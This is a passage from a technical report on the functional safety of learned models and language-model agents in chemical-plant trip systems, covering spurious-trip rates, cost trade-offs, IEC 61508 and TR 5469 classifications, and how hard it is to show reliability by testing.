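IEC 61508 classes a failure that causes a spurious trip as "safe". OREDA, a reliability database for offshore equipment, classes it as "critical" because it stops production. Lundteigen and Rausand note this difference in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* and distinguish three events that people often confuse. A spurious operation occurs when, for example, one transmitter falsely signals high pressure. A spurious trip occurs when the safety instrumented function (SIF) acts without a demand, and a spurious shutdown occurs when all or part of the process stops as well. With two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting, a false signal from one transmitter normally doesn't cause a trip or shutdown.

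Public figures for the cost of a spurious shutdown are scarce and vague. Burns & McDonnell, an engineering firm, says in its 2018 briefing *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown* that an unnecessary shutdown "can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars". The cost depends heavily on how long the plant takes to restart and what else relies on it. In the refinery steam system that PTQ describes, one needless trip could disrupt much of the refinery. A stopped unit may also have to burn its gas in the flare, which wastes product and causes pollution.

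False trips can also do physical harm. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list stress on equipment and hazards during the restart alongside lost production. Emerson's *Making refinery safety a top priority* says that a typical refinery spends less than 10% of its time starting up or shutting down, but that 20–30% of process safety incidents happen then. If so, an hour of start-up or shutdown is at least two to four times as dangerous as an hour of steady running. Emerson sells safety systems, and the figure is probably rough, but the 2005 Texas City explosion did happen during a start-up. In December of that year, BP's refinery at Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another tower during a start-up, and flames shot out of two furnaces.

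A false trip is occasionally a hazard in itself. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a valve closing without cause on the outlet of a production separator, the vessel that separates the oil, gas and water coming from a well. The well keeps flowing into the separator, which can no longer empty.

False trips can also lead to missed ones. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, warns that frequent false trips undermine operators' trust, and that staff may then bypass the safety function temporarily or permanently. Even a short bypass can mean that a function no longer meets SIL 2. Each false trip also makes people investigate and restart the process, which gives them more chances to make a mistake.

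IEC 61511 requires the safety requirements specification to give a maximum spurious trip rate for each SIF. Ye finds that engineers often overlook this requirement because they focus on the SIL, and that neither IEC standard provides a formula for the rate.

### How voting trades one error for the other

Let λₛ be the rate at which a single channel falsely calls for a trip, R the average time to repair it, and β the fraction of these false calls that affect every channel at once. Ye gives these spurious trip rates:

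- 1oo1: λₛ
- 1oo2: 2λₛ
- 2oo3: 6(1 − β)²λₛ²R + βλₛ

With 1oo2 voting, either channel can trip the plant alone, so the false trip rate doubles. With 2oo3 voting, any of the three channels can fail first, at a rate of 3λₛ. One of the other two must then fail before a technician repairs the first, which has a probability of about 2λₛR. Multiplying the two gives 6λₛ²R. The factor (1 − β)² removes the common cause failures, and the last term adds them back as a single event.

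Suppose each of the reactor's pressure transmitters has a false-call rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the same as its rate of dangerous undetected failures in the earlier PFDavg calculation. If repairs take 24 hours and β is 5% for both kinds of failure, the options, now including 2oo2, compare as follows.

| Voting | PFDavg of the transmitters | Spurious trips per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
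| 1oo1 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 57 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.0005 | 0.035 | 29 years |
| 2oo2 | 0.017 | 0.0009 | 1,100 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 | 1,100 years |

Each pair makes one error much rarer and roughly doubles the other. Adding a third transmitter gives most of both benefits, which helps explain why 2oo3 is popular. Petronas, the Malaysian oil company, found in a study of a new plant that 1oo2 transmitters gave poor availability and that 2oo3 was better, according to Control Global's *Safety excellence cuts costs, boosts profits at Petronas*. Petronas still used 1oo2 where that met the safety requirement.

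Real plants should expect shorter intervals than these, because the spurious trip rates of the logic solver and valves add to those of the transmitters. Two shutdown valves in series are safer than one, but either can close by accident and stop the flow. Sources also disagree about the common cause term. Lundteigen and Rausand show that the Norwegian PDS method doubles it for 2oo3, which would halve the interval to roughly 570 years.

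Lundteigen and Rausand also add a term for false demands. A flame detector may mistake reflected sunlight for a fire, or correctly detect a flame that comes from welding. The detector is not faulty in either case, and several identical detectors facing the same way would probably all react.

A learned model's false alarms would mostly be common cause failures. If engineers ran three copies of one model on the same data and took a 2oo3 vote, all three would make the same errors. In the formula, β would be 1 and the spurious trip rate would be λₛ, the same as for a single copy. The copies would also miss the same trips. Even for ordinary devices, Hauge and colleagues report that few people outside the nuclear industry have systematically studied common cause failures in the field. Models trained on different data and reading different sensors might do better, but engineers would have to measure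 how often they fail together.

### False alarms per decision and per year

The calculations in the rest of this section are illustrative. Their inputs are round numbers and do not come from a real plant.

A learned model with trip-only authority that decides once a second whether to trip the reactor makes about 31.5 million decisions a year. If it raises one false alarm per million decisions, each independent of the others, it will trip the reactor about 32 times a year, or once every 11 or 12 days. Few plants could operate like that, and staff would probably disconnect the model within a month or two. To cause only one spurious trip in ten years, the model could raise no more than about three false alarms per billion decisions.

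Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, say that data-driven models for common classification tasks generally misclassify between one case in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual precautions. At one in 1,000, a model that decides every second would raise about 86 false alarms a day, so even 99.9% accuracy is nowhere near enough. The rate varies a lot with the task, and a steady reactor may be much easier to classify than a photograph.

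The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. One second's readings are nearly the same as the next second's, so false alarms would come in runs. If each false alarm had an even chance of continuing into the next second, the same one-in-a-million rate would produce about 16 separate runs a year instead of 32.

That is a modest improvement, but it also weakens the obvious remedy of tripping only after two alarms in a row. If errors were independent, this remedy would cut the rate to one spurious trip in about 30,000 years. If errors come in runs, it would still leave about eight a year. Waiting longer would help more, but it uses up process safety time. Developers should therefore report false trips per year of plant operation, rather than an error rate per decision, and count them over long continuous records that include start-ups and sensor faults.

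### A veto that is wrong on 2% of real demands

Now suppose the model has veto authority. The conventional function has a PFDavg of 0.005, and the model wrongly blocks 2% of the real demands on which the function would have worked. The trip succeeds only if the hardware works and the model lets it act:

new PFDavg = 1 − (1 − 0.005)(1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.025

The model is right on 98% of real demands, but it still causes about four times as many missed trips as all the hardware faults together. This reduces the risk reduction factor from 200 to 40 and lowers the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

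To stay in the SIL 2 band, the model would have to block fewer than about one real demand in 200. Even that might not be enough, because the earlier hazard analysis for the reactor required a PFDavg of 0.0057. The hardware already accounts for 0.005 of that, so the model could block no more than about one real demand in 1,400.

Better hardware wouldn't raise the design above SIL 1 either. Even if the transmitters, logic solver and valves never failed, the PFDavg would still be 0.02.

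### Expected yearly cost

A plant might still argue that fewer spurious trips are worth the extra risk. A simple test is to add up the expected yearly cost of both errors:

yearly cost = D × PFDavg × L + S × C

Here D is the number of demands per year (including any that a learned controller causes), L is the loss from an accident, S is the number of spurious trips per year, and C is the cost of each spurious trip. Suppose the plant has 0.1 demands and 0.2 spurious trips a year, an accident costs $500 million, a spurious trip costs $2 million, and the veto prevents half of the spurious trips.

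| | Without the veto | With the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Missed trips | $250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Spurious trips | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Total per year | $650,000 | $1,450,000 |

The veto saves $200,000 a year in spurious trips and adds $1 million a year in expected accident losses. It would lose money even if it prevented every spurious trip. This loss would not show up in the plant's records for a long time, because the veto would cause a missed trip only about once in 500 years. In an average decade, the conventional logic would call for three trips, one real and two spurious. The model would usually block one of the spurious trips and allow the real one, so it would look like a success.

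The veto breaks even when the share of real demands it wrongly blocks equals the yearly saving on spurious trips divided by D × L. Here that is $200,000 divided by $50 million, or 0.4% (one real demand in 250).

The result depends on the assumed costs. If an accident cost $50 million, a veto that was wrong on 2% of demands would save about $100,000 a year. If an accident cost $500 million, each spurious trip would have to cost more than $10 million for the same veto to save money. The example's $2 million per spurious trip is already well above Burns & McDonnell's "hundreds of thousands". An accident cost of $500 million is well below the losses at Texas City or Buncefield, although those were exceptionally bad accidents.

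The assumption that a veto would halve spurious trips may also be optimistic, because a veto can override only trips initiated by the logic, not those caused by a burnt-out solenoid valve or a loss of air.

### When trip-only authority helps

A trip-only model cannot add missed trips of this kind, but it must prevent enough accidents to justify its false trips. Suppose first that it guards against the same high-pressure hazard as the existing trip. In the 61508 Association's worked example, the shutdown valves account for about 80% of the PFDavg. If that holds here, only 0.001 of the 0.005 comes from the transmitters and logic, and a model that closes the same valves can reduce only that part.

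If the model caught half of the demands that the transmitters and logic would miss, it would save:

0.1 × 0.0005 × $500 million = $25,000 a year

At $2 million per false trip, the model would lose money if it caused more than one in 80 years. With its own valves, it might catch half of all missed trips and save $125,000 a year, but it would still lose money if it caused more than one false trip in 16 years. There seems to be little point in adding a learned model to back up a trip that already works well.

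The case for a learned model is much stronger when no existing trip covers the hazard. Suppose a slow build-up of one reactant would cause a $500 million accident once in a hundred years, an expected loss of $5 million a year. A model that caught half of these events in time would save $2.5 million a year, enough to pay for about 1.25 false trips. If the model caused 32 false trips a year, they would cost about $64 million, far more than the $2.5 million it saved.

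So trip-only authority makes sense when the model covers a serious hazard that the conventional logic can't detect and causes no more than about one false trip a year. Each false trip also brings the hazards of a restart, which the $2 million may not include. Where a conventional sensor could detect the hazard, it would usually be the better choice, as a working high-level trip would have been for the tower at Texas City.

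### Why production gains cannot offset risk to people

The table of yearly costs assumes that every missed trip leads to an accident. The reactor also has a relief valve, which fails one time in a hundred in the earlier example. With the valve included, the veto adds only about $10,000 a year in expected accident losses and still saves $200,000 in spurious trips, which reverses the financial result.

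However, the veto makes the vessel more likely to burst. The earlier hazard analysis set the tolerable frequency of rupture at five per million years. Without the veto, the expected frequency is 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01, which is also five per million years. (The hazard analysis could allow a slightly higher PFDavg, 0.0057, because it used 0.088 demands a year instead of 0.1.) With the veto, the frequency is about 25 per million years. The plant would earn about $190,000 a year by exposing people to five times the risk it had judged tolerable.

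Jahanian describes two ways to compare estimated risks with tolerable ones. One sets a separate limit for each class of consequence and requires every limit to be met. The other multiplies each frequency by a severity, adds up the results and compares the total with a single threshold, so a low result in one class can offset a high one in another. If a company included lost production in the total, enough avoided shutdowns could offset a higher chance of killing someone. The company would also have to put a price on a life. Jahanian notes that analysts avoid doing this when they use labels such as "minor" and "major".

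Harm to people warrants a separate limit because those who bear the risk often don't share in the gain. All 15 people who died at Texas City were contractors working in or near temporary trailers. At Buncefield, much of the damage was to neighbouring homes and businesses. The plant owner's expected-cost calculation would include these people's losses as just another expense, or omit them.

Cost affects where the limit is set. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, written after Buncefield, says that industry and the community have to settle the balance between preventing risk, keeping operations viable and the value of those operations to society. It assigns regulators to represent society. Cost also matters when a plant within the limit has to decide whether a further safety measure is worth its price. But a plant can't change the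 limit on its own each time a model finds a cheaper way to run.

The strongest defense of the veto is that spurious trips also endanger people, because restarts are dangerous. This argument compares harm with harm, so it doesn't require putting a price on a life. In the example, the veto avoids one restart every ten years and adds about 20 ruptures per million years. It would make people safer overall if each restart carried more than about a one in 5,000 chance of an equally bad accident. A difficult start-up could conceivably be that dangerous. But the plant would need good evidence for the figure, and such a dangerous restart would need better protection of its own, with or without the veto.

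## What do the functional safety standards say about learned software?

A plant can't use a learned model in a trip until an assessor accepts it, even where the costs favour the model. The assessor would start from IEC 61508-3:2010, the software part of the general standard. That edition has one line on artificial intelligence, and engineers disagree about what that line covers. The fullest published guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A third edition of IEC 61508 will use the report's categories, but it is not out yet.

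### The 2010 table entry

The line is row 5 of Table A.2, a list of techniques for designing the architecture of safety software, and its full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The rows around it are mostly ways to keep a program working when something inside it goes wrong, such as error-detecting codes, retrying a failed operation, or dropping less important functions first. The standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, as the chip maker Analog Devices explains in a blog post, *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*.

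Designers may use a technique that IEC 61508-3 marks "not recommended", but Annex A requires them to explain why during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) lists the properties that the standard treats AI as putting at risk: correctness against the safety requirements, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour, and a design that people can verify and test. A team that wanted AI in the reactor's SIL 2 trip would have to show how it had secured each of these by other means, which would be especially hard for simplicity.

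Sovrano and Masetti read the row broadly and conclude that IEC 61508 "practically" forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. Analog Devices also applies the row to AI in general, including deep learning, and gives complexity as one of the main objections.

The narrow reading relies on the words "fault correction", because a neural network that reads pressures and decides whether to close the feed valve is not correcting faults in the software. The row also refers to clause C.3.9 in Part 7 of the standard, which is surprisingly positive about AI. It describes AI as able to support supervision "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system". A diverse channel does the same job as another by different means. *AI at work* (2021) cites this clause as favourable to AI, but finds that IEC 61508 does not consider the specifics of AI systems, let alone learning ones.

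The meaning of "artificial intelligence" has also changed. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that much early AI was symbolic, meaning it followed explicit logic, but that people now mostly use the term for machine learning. Engineers can check most symbolic software with ordinary methods. The committee that wrote row 5 may well have been thinking of rule-based systems.

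The railway software standard has a clearer rule. Its equivalent table has a row for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", according to the amendment plans in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*. The working group intends to remind readers that the table mainly covers the architecture of safety functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

The narrow reading fits the wording of row 5 better, but it doesn't help a neural network much, because the rest of the tables still apply. An annex of TR 5469 goes through them row by row. Many techniques work for AI as they do for other software, including black-box testing, a guaranteed response time and configuration management. Others suit the code that runs a model but not the model itself:

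- Coding standards are usable for the software libraries and "very difficult" for the model.
- Formal verification, which proves properties of a program mathematically, is possible to some degree but hardly for a whole AI system.
- Tracing each requirement forward into the software is difficult when nobody can write the requirement down completely. The report's example is a system that must detect all pedestrians, including a person in a wheelchair.

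A designer who convinced the assessor that row 5 was irrelevant would therefore still have to justify leaving out several other techniques. Ladkin argues more generally that the methods in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software whose inner workings people can't analyse. Adler and Klaes doubt that the standard's basic approach of using the SIL to determine the list of safety measures can carry over to machine learning.

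### Usage levels in TR 5469

Egawa and Mariani (2022) report in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* that the committee wrote TR 5469 in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508-3. Ladkin explains that nothing in a technical report such as TR 5469 is mandatory, although courts and other outsiders may still take it as a statement of good practice.

The report classifies a proposal by what the AI does, which determines its usage level, and by how well engineers can show that it is safe. The examples in this table apply the definitions to the reactor.

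| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A network that closes the feed valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A network that checks the pressure transmitters for faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that drafts the trip logic |
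| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that drafts a fault display for technicians |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller that changes how often the pressure reaches 3,000 kPa |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model that estimates energy use from a one-way copy of the data |

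Diagnostics (A2) don't operate valves, but TR 5469 warns that their evaluation depends on how much the system relies on them. The single pressure transmitter in the earlier example had a PFDavg of about 0.009 with a yearly test. If a plant added a network that it believed would catch 90% of the hidden faults within a day, the calculated PFDavg would fall to about 0.0009. If the network caught only half of them, the true figure would be about 0.0044, almost five times higher than calculated.

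The distinction between levels A1 and C matters most for trip-only authority. Level C includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to reaching an acceptable level of risk. A trip-only model could qualify for level C if the reactor was already safe enough without it and the plant claimed no risk-reduction credit for it. If the plant needs the model to reduce risk to a tolerable level, the model belongs in A1.

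This is awkward for hazards that no conventional trip covers, where a learned trip is most worthwhile. The plant's owner would probably want to claim credit for the learned trip there, and would then face the heaviest burden of proof. A model with veto authority would always be in A1, because a wrong veto would block a trip that was needed.

### Technology classes

The technology class describes how far engineers can show that the AI meets functional safety requirements:

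- **Class I:** they can develop and review it with the existing standards.
- **Class II:** the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** the existing standards are not enough, and no known set of extra methods fills the gap.

TR 5469 notes that the extra methods work better in some applications than in others, so the same kind of network could be class II in one plant and class III in another. Parts of one system can also belong to different classes. The C++ libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

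A model's class depends largely on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If engineers set them by hand, the parameters reflect knowledge that an assessor can review. If an algorithm fits them to data, the model can still be class I as long as engineers can analyse and verify the parameters afterwards. A neural network's parameters are often too complex for engineers to do this.

For class II, the report divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. At each stage the team chooses the properties it needs, finds methods that address them and sets acceptance criteria. On the reactor, a criterion for the data might be a minimum number of recorded or simulated runaways from each known cause. Egawa and Mariani's example for the learning stage is verifiability, which requires the team to decide how to assess the network's performance and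 how to tell when verification is complete. For the output stage, the team might specify what happens when a technician fits a new transmitter whose readings differ slightly from those in the training data.

The team then combines the criteria into an argument that the risk is acceptable. The required level of safety is the same whether or not a function uses AI, so a network in the reactor's trip would have to meet the same PFDavg target of 0.0057 as a threshold would.

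Neural networks make this work harder because retraining for one hazard can change the response to another, a problem with no close parallel in ordinary trip logic. Engineers normally give each hazard its own protection and test it separately. If they train a network on more examples of cooling failures, its response to a surge in the feed may change too, so they have to test both responses again.

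TR 5469 combines the usage levels and classes as follows.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra requirements for the case | No adequate methods known |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

A footnote restricts levels A1 to C to models that learn only during development, so models that keep learning in service are possible only at level D. The scheme is officially an example, so a designer could propose a different one.

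### Five proposals

The table classifies the following proposals using the definitions in TR 5469, which does not classify them itself. An assessor could reasonably disagree with some of the classes.

| Proposal | Usage level | Likely class | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear soft sensor that feeds the trip | A1 | I | Existing standards apply |
| Small fixed neural network that trips | A1, or C if the plant claims no credit | II at best | Extra requirements needed |
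| Network that trips and retrains online | A1 | III | Excluded |
| Learned controller above the SIS | C | II, or I if very simple | Class II needs extra requirements |
| Language-model agent | A1 if it orders shutdowns, C if it advises or supervises | III | No adequate methods known |

A soft sensor estimates something that no instrument measures directly. On the reactor, it might estimate the amount of unreacted feed from the temperature, pressure, feed flow and coolant flow. A linear soft sensor multiplies each reading by a fitted number and adds the results. An engineer can compare each fitted number with the known chemistry. The highest and lowest estimates always occur when each reading is at the top or bottom of its range, so with four inputs the engineer can find them by checking 16 combinations. The estimate may still be wrong if the reaction isn't linear, but process engineers are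 used to looking for that kind of mistake.

The soft sensor also counts against the broad reading of row 5. TR 5469 lists linear functions among its examples of AI models. If the row covered everything TR 5469 calls AI, IEC 61508 would advise against using a fitted straight line in a SIL 2 function, which the committee seems unlikely to have intended.

**The small fixed neural network.** "Fixed" means that the developers train the network and then freeze it before validation, so the network that engineers tested is the one that runs. But even a network with ten inputs and a single layer of 20 units has 241 parameters, and none of them has to correspond to anything in the plant. In theory, a network could be class I if people could explain its behaviour completely. More realistically, it would be class II if the team found methods that the assessor accepted, and class III if they didn't, despite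 its small size.

The footnote on learning in service in TR 5469 rules out using a network that retrains online to control a trip. Each update would move the network further from the version engineers tested. Elsewhere the report is a little less strict, advising very careful consideration before using such a system at levels A to C. The practical alternative is to collect data continuously but retrain offline, and to treat every new version as a modification. TR 5469 recommends deciding during development which events should trigger a change to the model and what has to happen then.

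A learned controller above the SIS can be level C even though it can't alter the trip, because the report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The supervising model in Alhazmi's simulation created one such demand. If a learned controller doubled the reactor's demands from 0.088 to 0.176 a year, the required PFDavg would halve to about 0.0028. An unchanged trip with a PFDavg of 0.005 would then no longer be good enough, even though it would still be in the SIL 2 band. To claim level D, the plant would have to show that its limits on the controller prevent it from affecting the demand rate.

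Ladkin argues that TR 5469 does not fit learned controllers well. Ladkin says the report treats the AI as an oracle, a store of knowledge that conventional software consults to make a prediction. An adaptive controller sends commands to actuators and may change itself as it runs. Ladkin's example is a neural network that adjusted the controls of a modified F-15 fighter flown by NASA. Part of the criticism may apply only to an earlier draft, because Ladkin quotes a passage about an algorithm that consults a model, whereas the Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes a model and its parameters. The definition of level C does not depend on either description, so the classification of the controller stands, but the report's advice on how to make such a controller safe may be less useful.

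A language-model agent that could order a shutdown would be making safety decisions automatically, which puts it at level A1. Class III seems right for now, because there is no accepted set of methods for showing that such a model will respond correctly to every plant state. An agent that only supervises the control system, or advises operators who then act, can still change the demand rate, so it falls under level C. Applied strictly, the scheme offers no accepted route for that agent either, unless the plant can isolate it well enough to claim level D. An agent that helps engineers write trip logic would come under level B1 and the rules for development tools.

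### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition will bring the three classes into IEC 61508 itself. IEC circulated a draft in early 2025, and the British standards body BSI published the draft's proposed scope in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The draft applies to class I software, applies to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, and does not include class III software.

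For the reactor, the standard would therefore cover the linear soft sensor but not the language-model agent. It would cover the small neural network only if the team could show that the network was class II and met the additional requirements.

According to a note in the draft, the SIL concept can also apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. This could mislead buyers, because a manufacturer might truthfully sell a computer as suitable for SIL 2 and run a class III model on it, even though the rating would cover only the hardware.

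IEC registered the final text of Part 3, the software part, on 1 June 2026. After the November vote, IEC still listed Parts 1, 2, 3 and 7 as in development. The Slovenian catalogue entry for the IEC draft of Part 3 gave a forecast publication date of September 2026, but the 61508 Association's estimate of early 2027 now looks more realistic.

The final draft appears to keep the classes. IEC's public summary lists a clarification on "artificial intelligence (software technology class)" and references to outside guidance among the main changes to Part 1. This is consistent with the 2025 wording, but the summary does not reproduce the clause, so the exact treatment of class II could have changed.

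The future of row 5 is also uncertain. TR 5469 described the entry as under review for future editions. The IEC list of changes to Part 3 does not mention it, and the list for Part 7, the part containing the favourable clause C.3.9, does not mention AI either. The changes to Part 3 include separate guidance on "data driven systems", but this probably doesn't mean machine learning, because the corresponding annex in the 2025 draft was about systems that engineers configure with application data.

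If row 5 remains as it is, the third edition could be confusing, because Part 1 would accept class II software with extra requirements while a table in Part 3 would still mark "artificial intelligence" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. Reading the row narrowly, as covering only fault correction, would resolve the conflict.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440 and IEC 61511

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the guidance in TR 5469 into something designers can follow and assessors can check. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements, which a technical report like TR 5469 cannot. According to BSI, a joint working group of the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC subcommittee on functional safety is writing it. The series covers the same three cases as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a development tool.

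The TS 22440 series has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples of application. According to ISO/IEC, Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, a fairly early stage with at least one more vote to come. The status of Parts 1 and 2 is less clear. Part 1 matters most because it contains the requirements, which the 2025 draft of IEC 61508 relies on for class II software. If the third edition of IEC 61508 is published before TS 22440 is finished, it would cover a team's small neural network only in combination with an unfinished document.

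Process plants may have to wait longer to use the software classes. The 61508 Association notes that the same IEC subcommittee, SC 65A, is responsible for both IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, which should help to keep them consistent. But IEC has not announced a date for a new IEC 61511 that takes account of the classes. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 cites the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, and under the usual rule for dated references, only the cited edition applies. An assessor might still accept the third edition as better evidence of current practice. On a strict reading, though, a plant that follows IEC 61511 would have to deal with the 2010 version of row 5 until IEC amends or replaces that standard.

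## Can the reliability of a learned trip be demonstrated?

A neural network in the reactor's high-pressure trip would have to meet the trip's PFDavg target of 0.0057. Developers of learned models usually report accuracy on test data rather than PFDavg. High accuracy doesn't imply a low PFDavg, and the evidence needed to establish one is hard to collect.

### Why test accuracy is not PFDavg

Suppose a test set contains 9,990 readings from normal operation and 10 from real demands. A model that never trips classifies 99.9% of the readings correctly and misses every demand, so its PFDavg is 1. Only the ten demands count toward PFDavg, and demands make up an even smaller share of real plant records.

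Detection rates are more relevant, but researchers usually calculate them per sample. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) uses the common definition, which takes the samples recorded during a fault and counts the percentage that the model flags. A rate of 80% could mean that the model detects every fault after a delay, or that it detects four faults in five immediately and never detects the fifth. The second case would be a PFDavg of 0.2 on real demands.

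The errors are also systematic failures, not random wear. If a frozen model misses a certain pattern of readings today, it will miss the same pattern in ten years, and a yearly proof test that uses other readings will pass every time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calls the inputs on which a program fails its "failure region". The only random element is which demand the plant produces. The model's contribution to PFDavg is therefore the probability that the next real demand falls in its failure region, which no handbook of failure rates can provide.

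### How many demands a test needs

The direct way to estimate this probability is to expose the model to demands and count its failures. Let p be the true probability that it misses a demand. If the demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, a team needs a test that a model at the limit would pass no more than one time in twenty:

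(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is roughly 3/p. The last column below assumes one real demand every ten years.

| Claim | Demands without a failure | Plant-years |
|---|---|---|
| PFDavg below 0.1 (SIL 1) | 29 | 290 |
| PFDavg below 0.01 (SIL 2) | 299 | 2,990 |
| PFDavg below 0.001 (SIL 3) | 2,995 | 29,950 |

A company running the same frozen model in 100 identical reactors would still need about 30 years to reach 299 demands. Showing that the model meets the reactor's own target, which allows it to miss only about one demand in 1,400, would take over 4,000 demands.

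These figures apply only if the trip never fails during testing. A team that wants to tolerate one failure has to plan for 473 demands at the SIL 2 limit instead of 299.

The demands must also be representative and independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) accepts independence as reasonable when demands are rare and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. A real trip fits that description quite well. But the paper also warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. A team that produces 299 test demands by varying the speed of one cooling failure has thoroughly tested only one kind of demand.

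### The limits of testing, and three replies

Littlewood and Strigini gave the classic statement of the problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They examined testing, models of how reliability improves as developers fix faults, calculations based on redundancy, and appeals to good engineering practice. In a retrospective 20 years later, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they recall that each kind of evidence ran into limits as the requirements became stricter. Combining them helped, but not enough for the most demanding targets. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 340,000 years of operation without a failure.

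*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508-3 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4, while Part 7 of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. A process trip has a much easier target. Computers can easily run 299 or even 4,000 tests, but it is hard to get that many realistic demands for a SIL 2 trip.

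One response to the classic argument is to use Bayesian methods, which combine test results with what an assessor already believes. A vague starting belief hardly helps. An assessor who considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely needs 298 successful demands instead of 299. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) uses the same starting belief in an example. After 4,602 demands without a failure, the software has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly, but only an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000.

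A strong starting belief reduces the number of test demands much more. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous faults, and assumes that otherwise its probability of failure on demand is just above 0.01. Then 75 successful demands are enough for 95% confidence in SIL 2. That belief might be reasonable for a program that makes three comparisons and takes a vote, which engineers can check completely, but few people would hold it about a neural network. An assessor who was only 10% sure would need 512 demands, more than the simple test requires, because this method assumes the worst case for the remaining 90%.

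Expert confidence also has to be very high before it supports a low PFDavg. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that experts can rarely be certain of a reliability claim. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a model's PFDavg is below 0.01 but cannot put any limit on it in the remaining 5% of cases. If the model always fails in those cases, the overall chance of a missed trip could be almost 0.06, which is only SIL 1.

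Keeping failures in the count matters more for learned models than for ordinary code. After a test failure, developers naturally want to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. The 2025 paper cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to count the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing. A team that adds each missed demand to the training data, retrains and restarts the test could eventually get 299 successes partly by luck.

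Prior use is the remaining way to demonstrate reliability, and it gives better evidence about false trips than about missed ones. A plant can connect a frozen model to live data without letting it act, and record what it would have done. A decade of these records might include only one real demand, meaning an event that requires a shutdown, so they provide little evidence about missed trips. But three plant-years in which the model would have caused no false trips are enough for 95% confidence that it would cause fewer than one a year, assuming that false trips occur at random and the records include start-ups.

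### Can simulation supply the missing demands?

A process simulator can produce 299 runaways in an afternoon, including ones that nobody would provoke in a real plant. It can also repeat them exactly after each change to the learned model. But the numbers above apply only if the simulated demands occur in the same proportions as real ones and produce the same sensor readings.

Suppose a simulator reproduces the causes of 95% of real demands and the model never fails on those. If the model misses half of the remaining 5%, its PFDavg is 0.025. Another million simulated runs would not reveal this. To keep PFDavg below 0.01 with the same miss rate on uncovered demands, the simulator would have to cover more than 98% of real demands. At Texas City, the danger came from a start-up with the tower's outlet closed and a badly calibrated level transmitter. Engineers could have simulated both conditions,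 but only if they had thought to include them.

Real data for checking a simulator are scarce. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* found no published incident report on ethylene oxide with detailed readings over time, even though one release in the United States in 2023 exceeded 14 tonnes. Some researchers now create faults on purpose in small plants. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) presents data from a laboratory plant that can reproduce most kinds of fault found at industrial scale. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) pairs such experiments with simulations of the same runs, so developers can see where the two differ. The chemical company BASF has also released data from an industrial process, but with far fewer annotations.

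This is probably the best available way to produce realistic demands. Scale is still a problem, because a small vessel loses heat through its walls much faster than a large one, and a runaway in it develops differently.

### Results on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark

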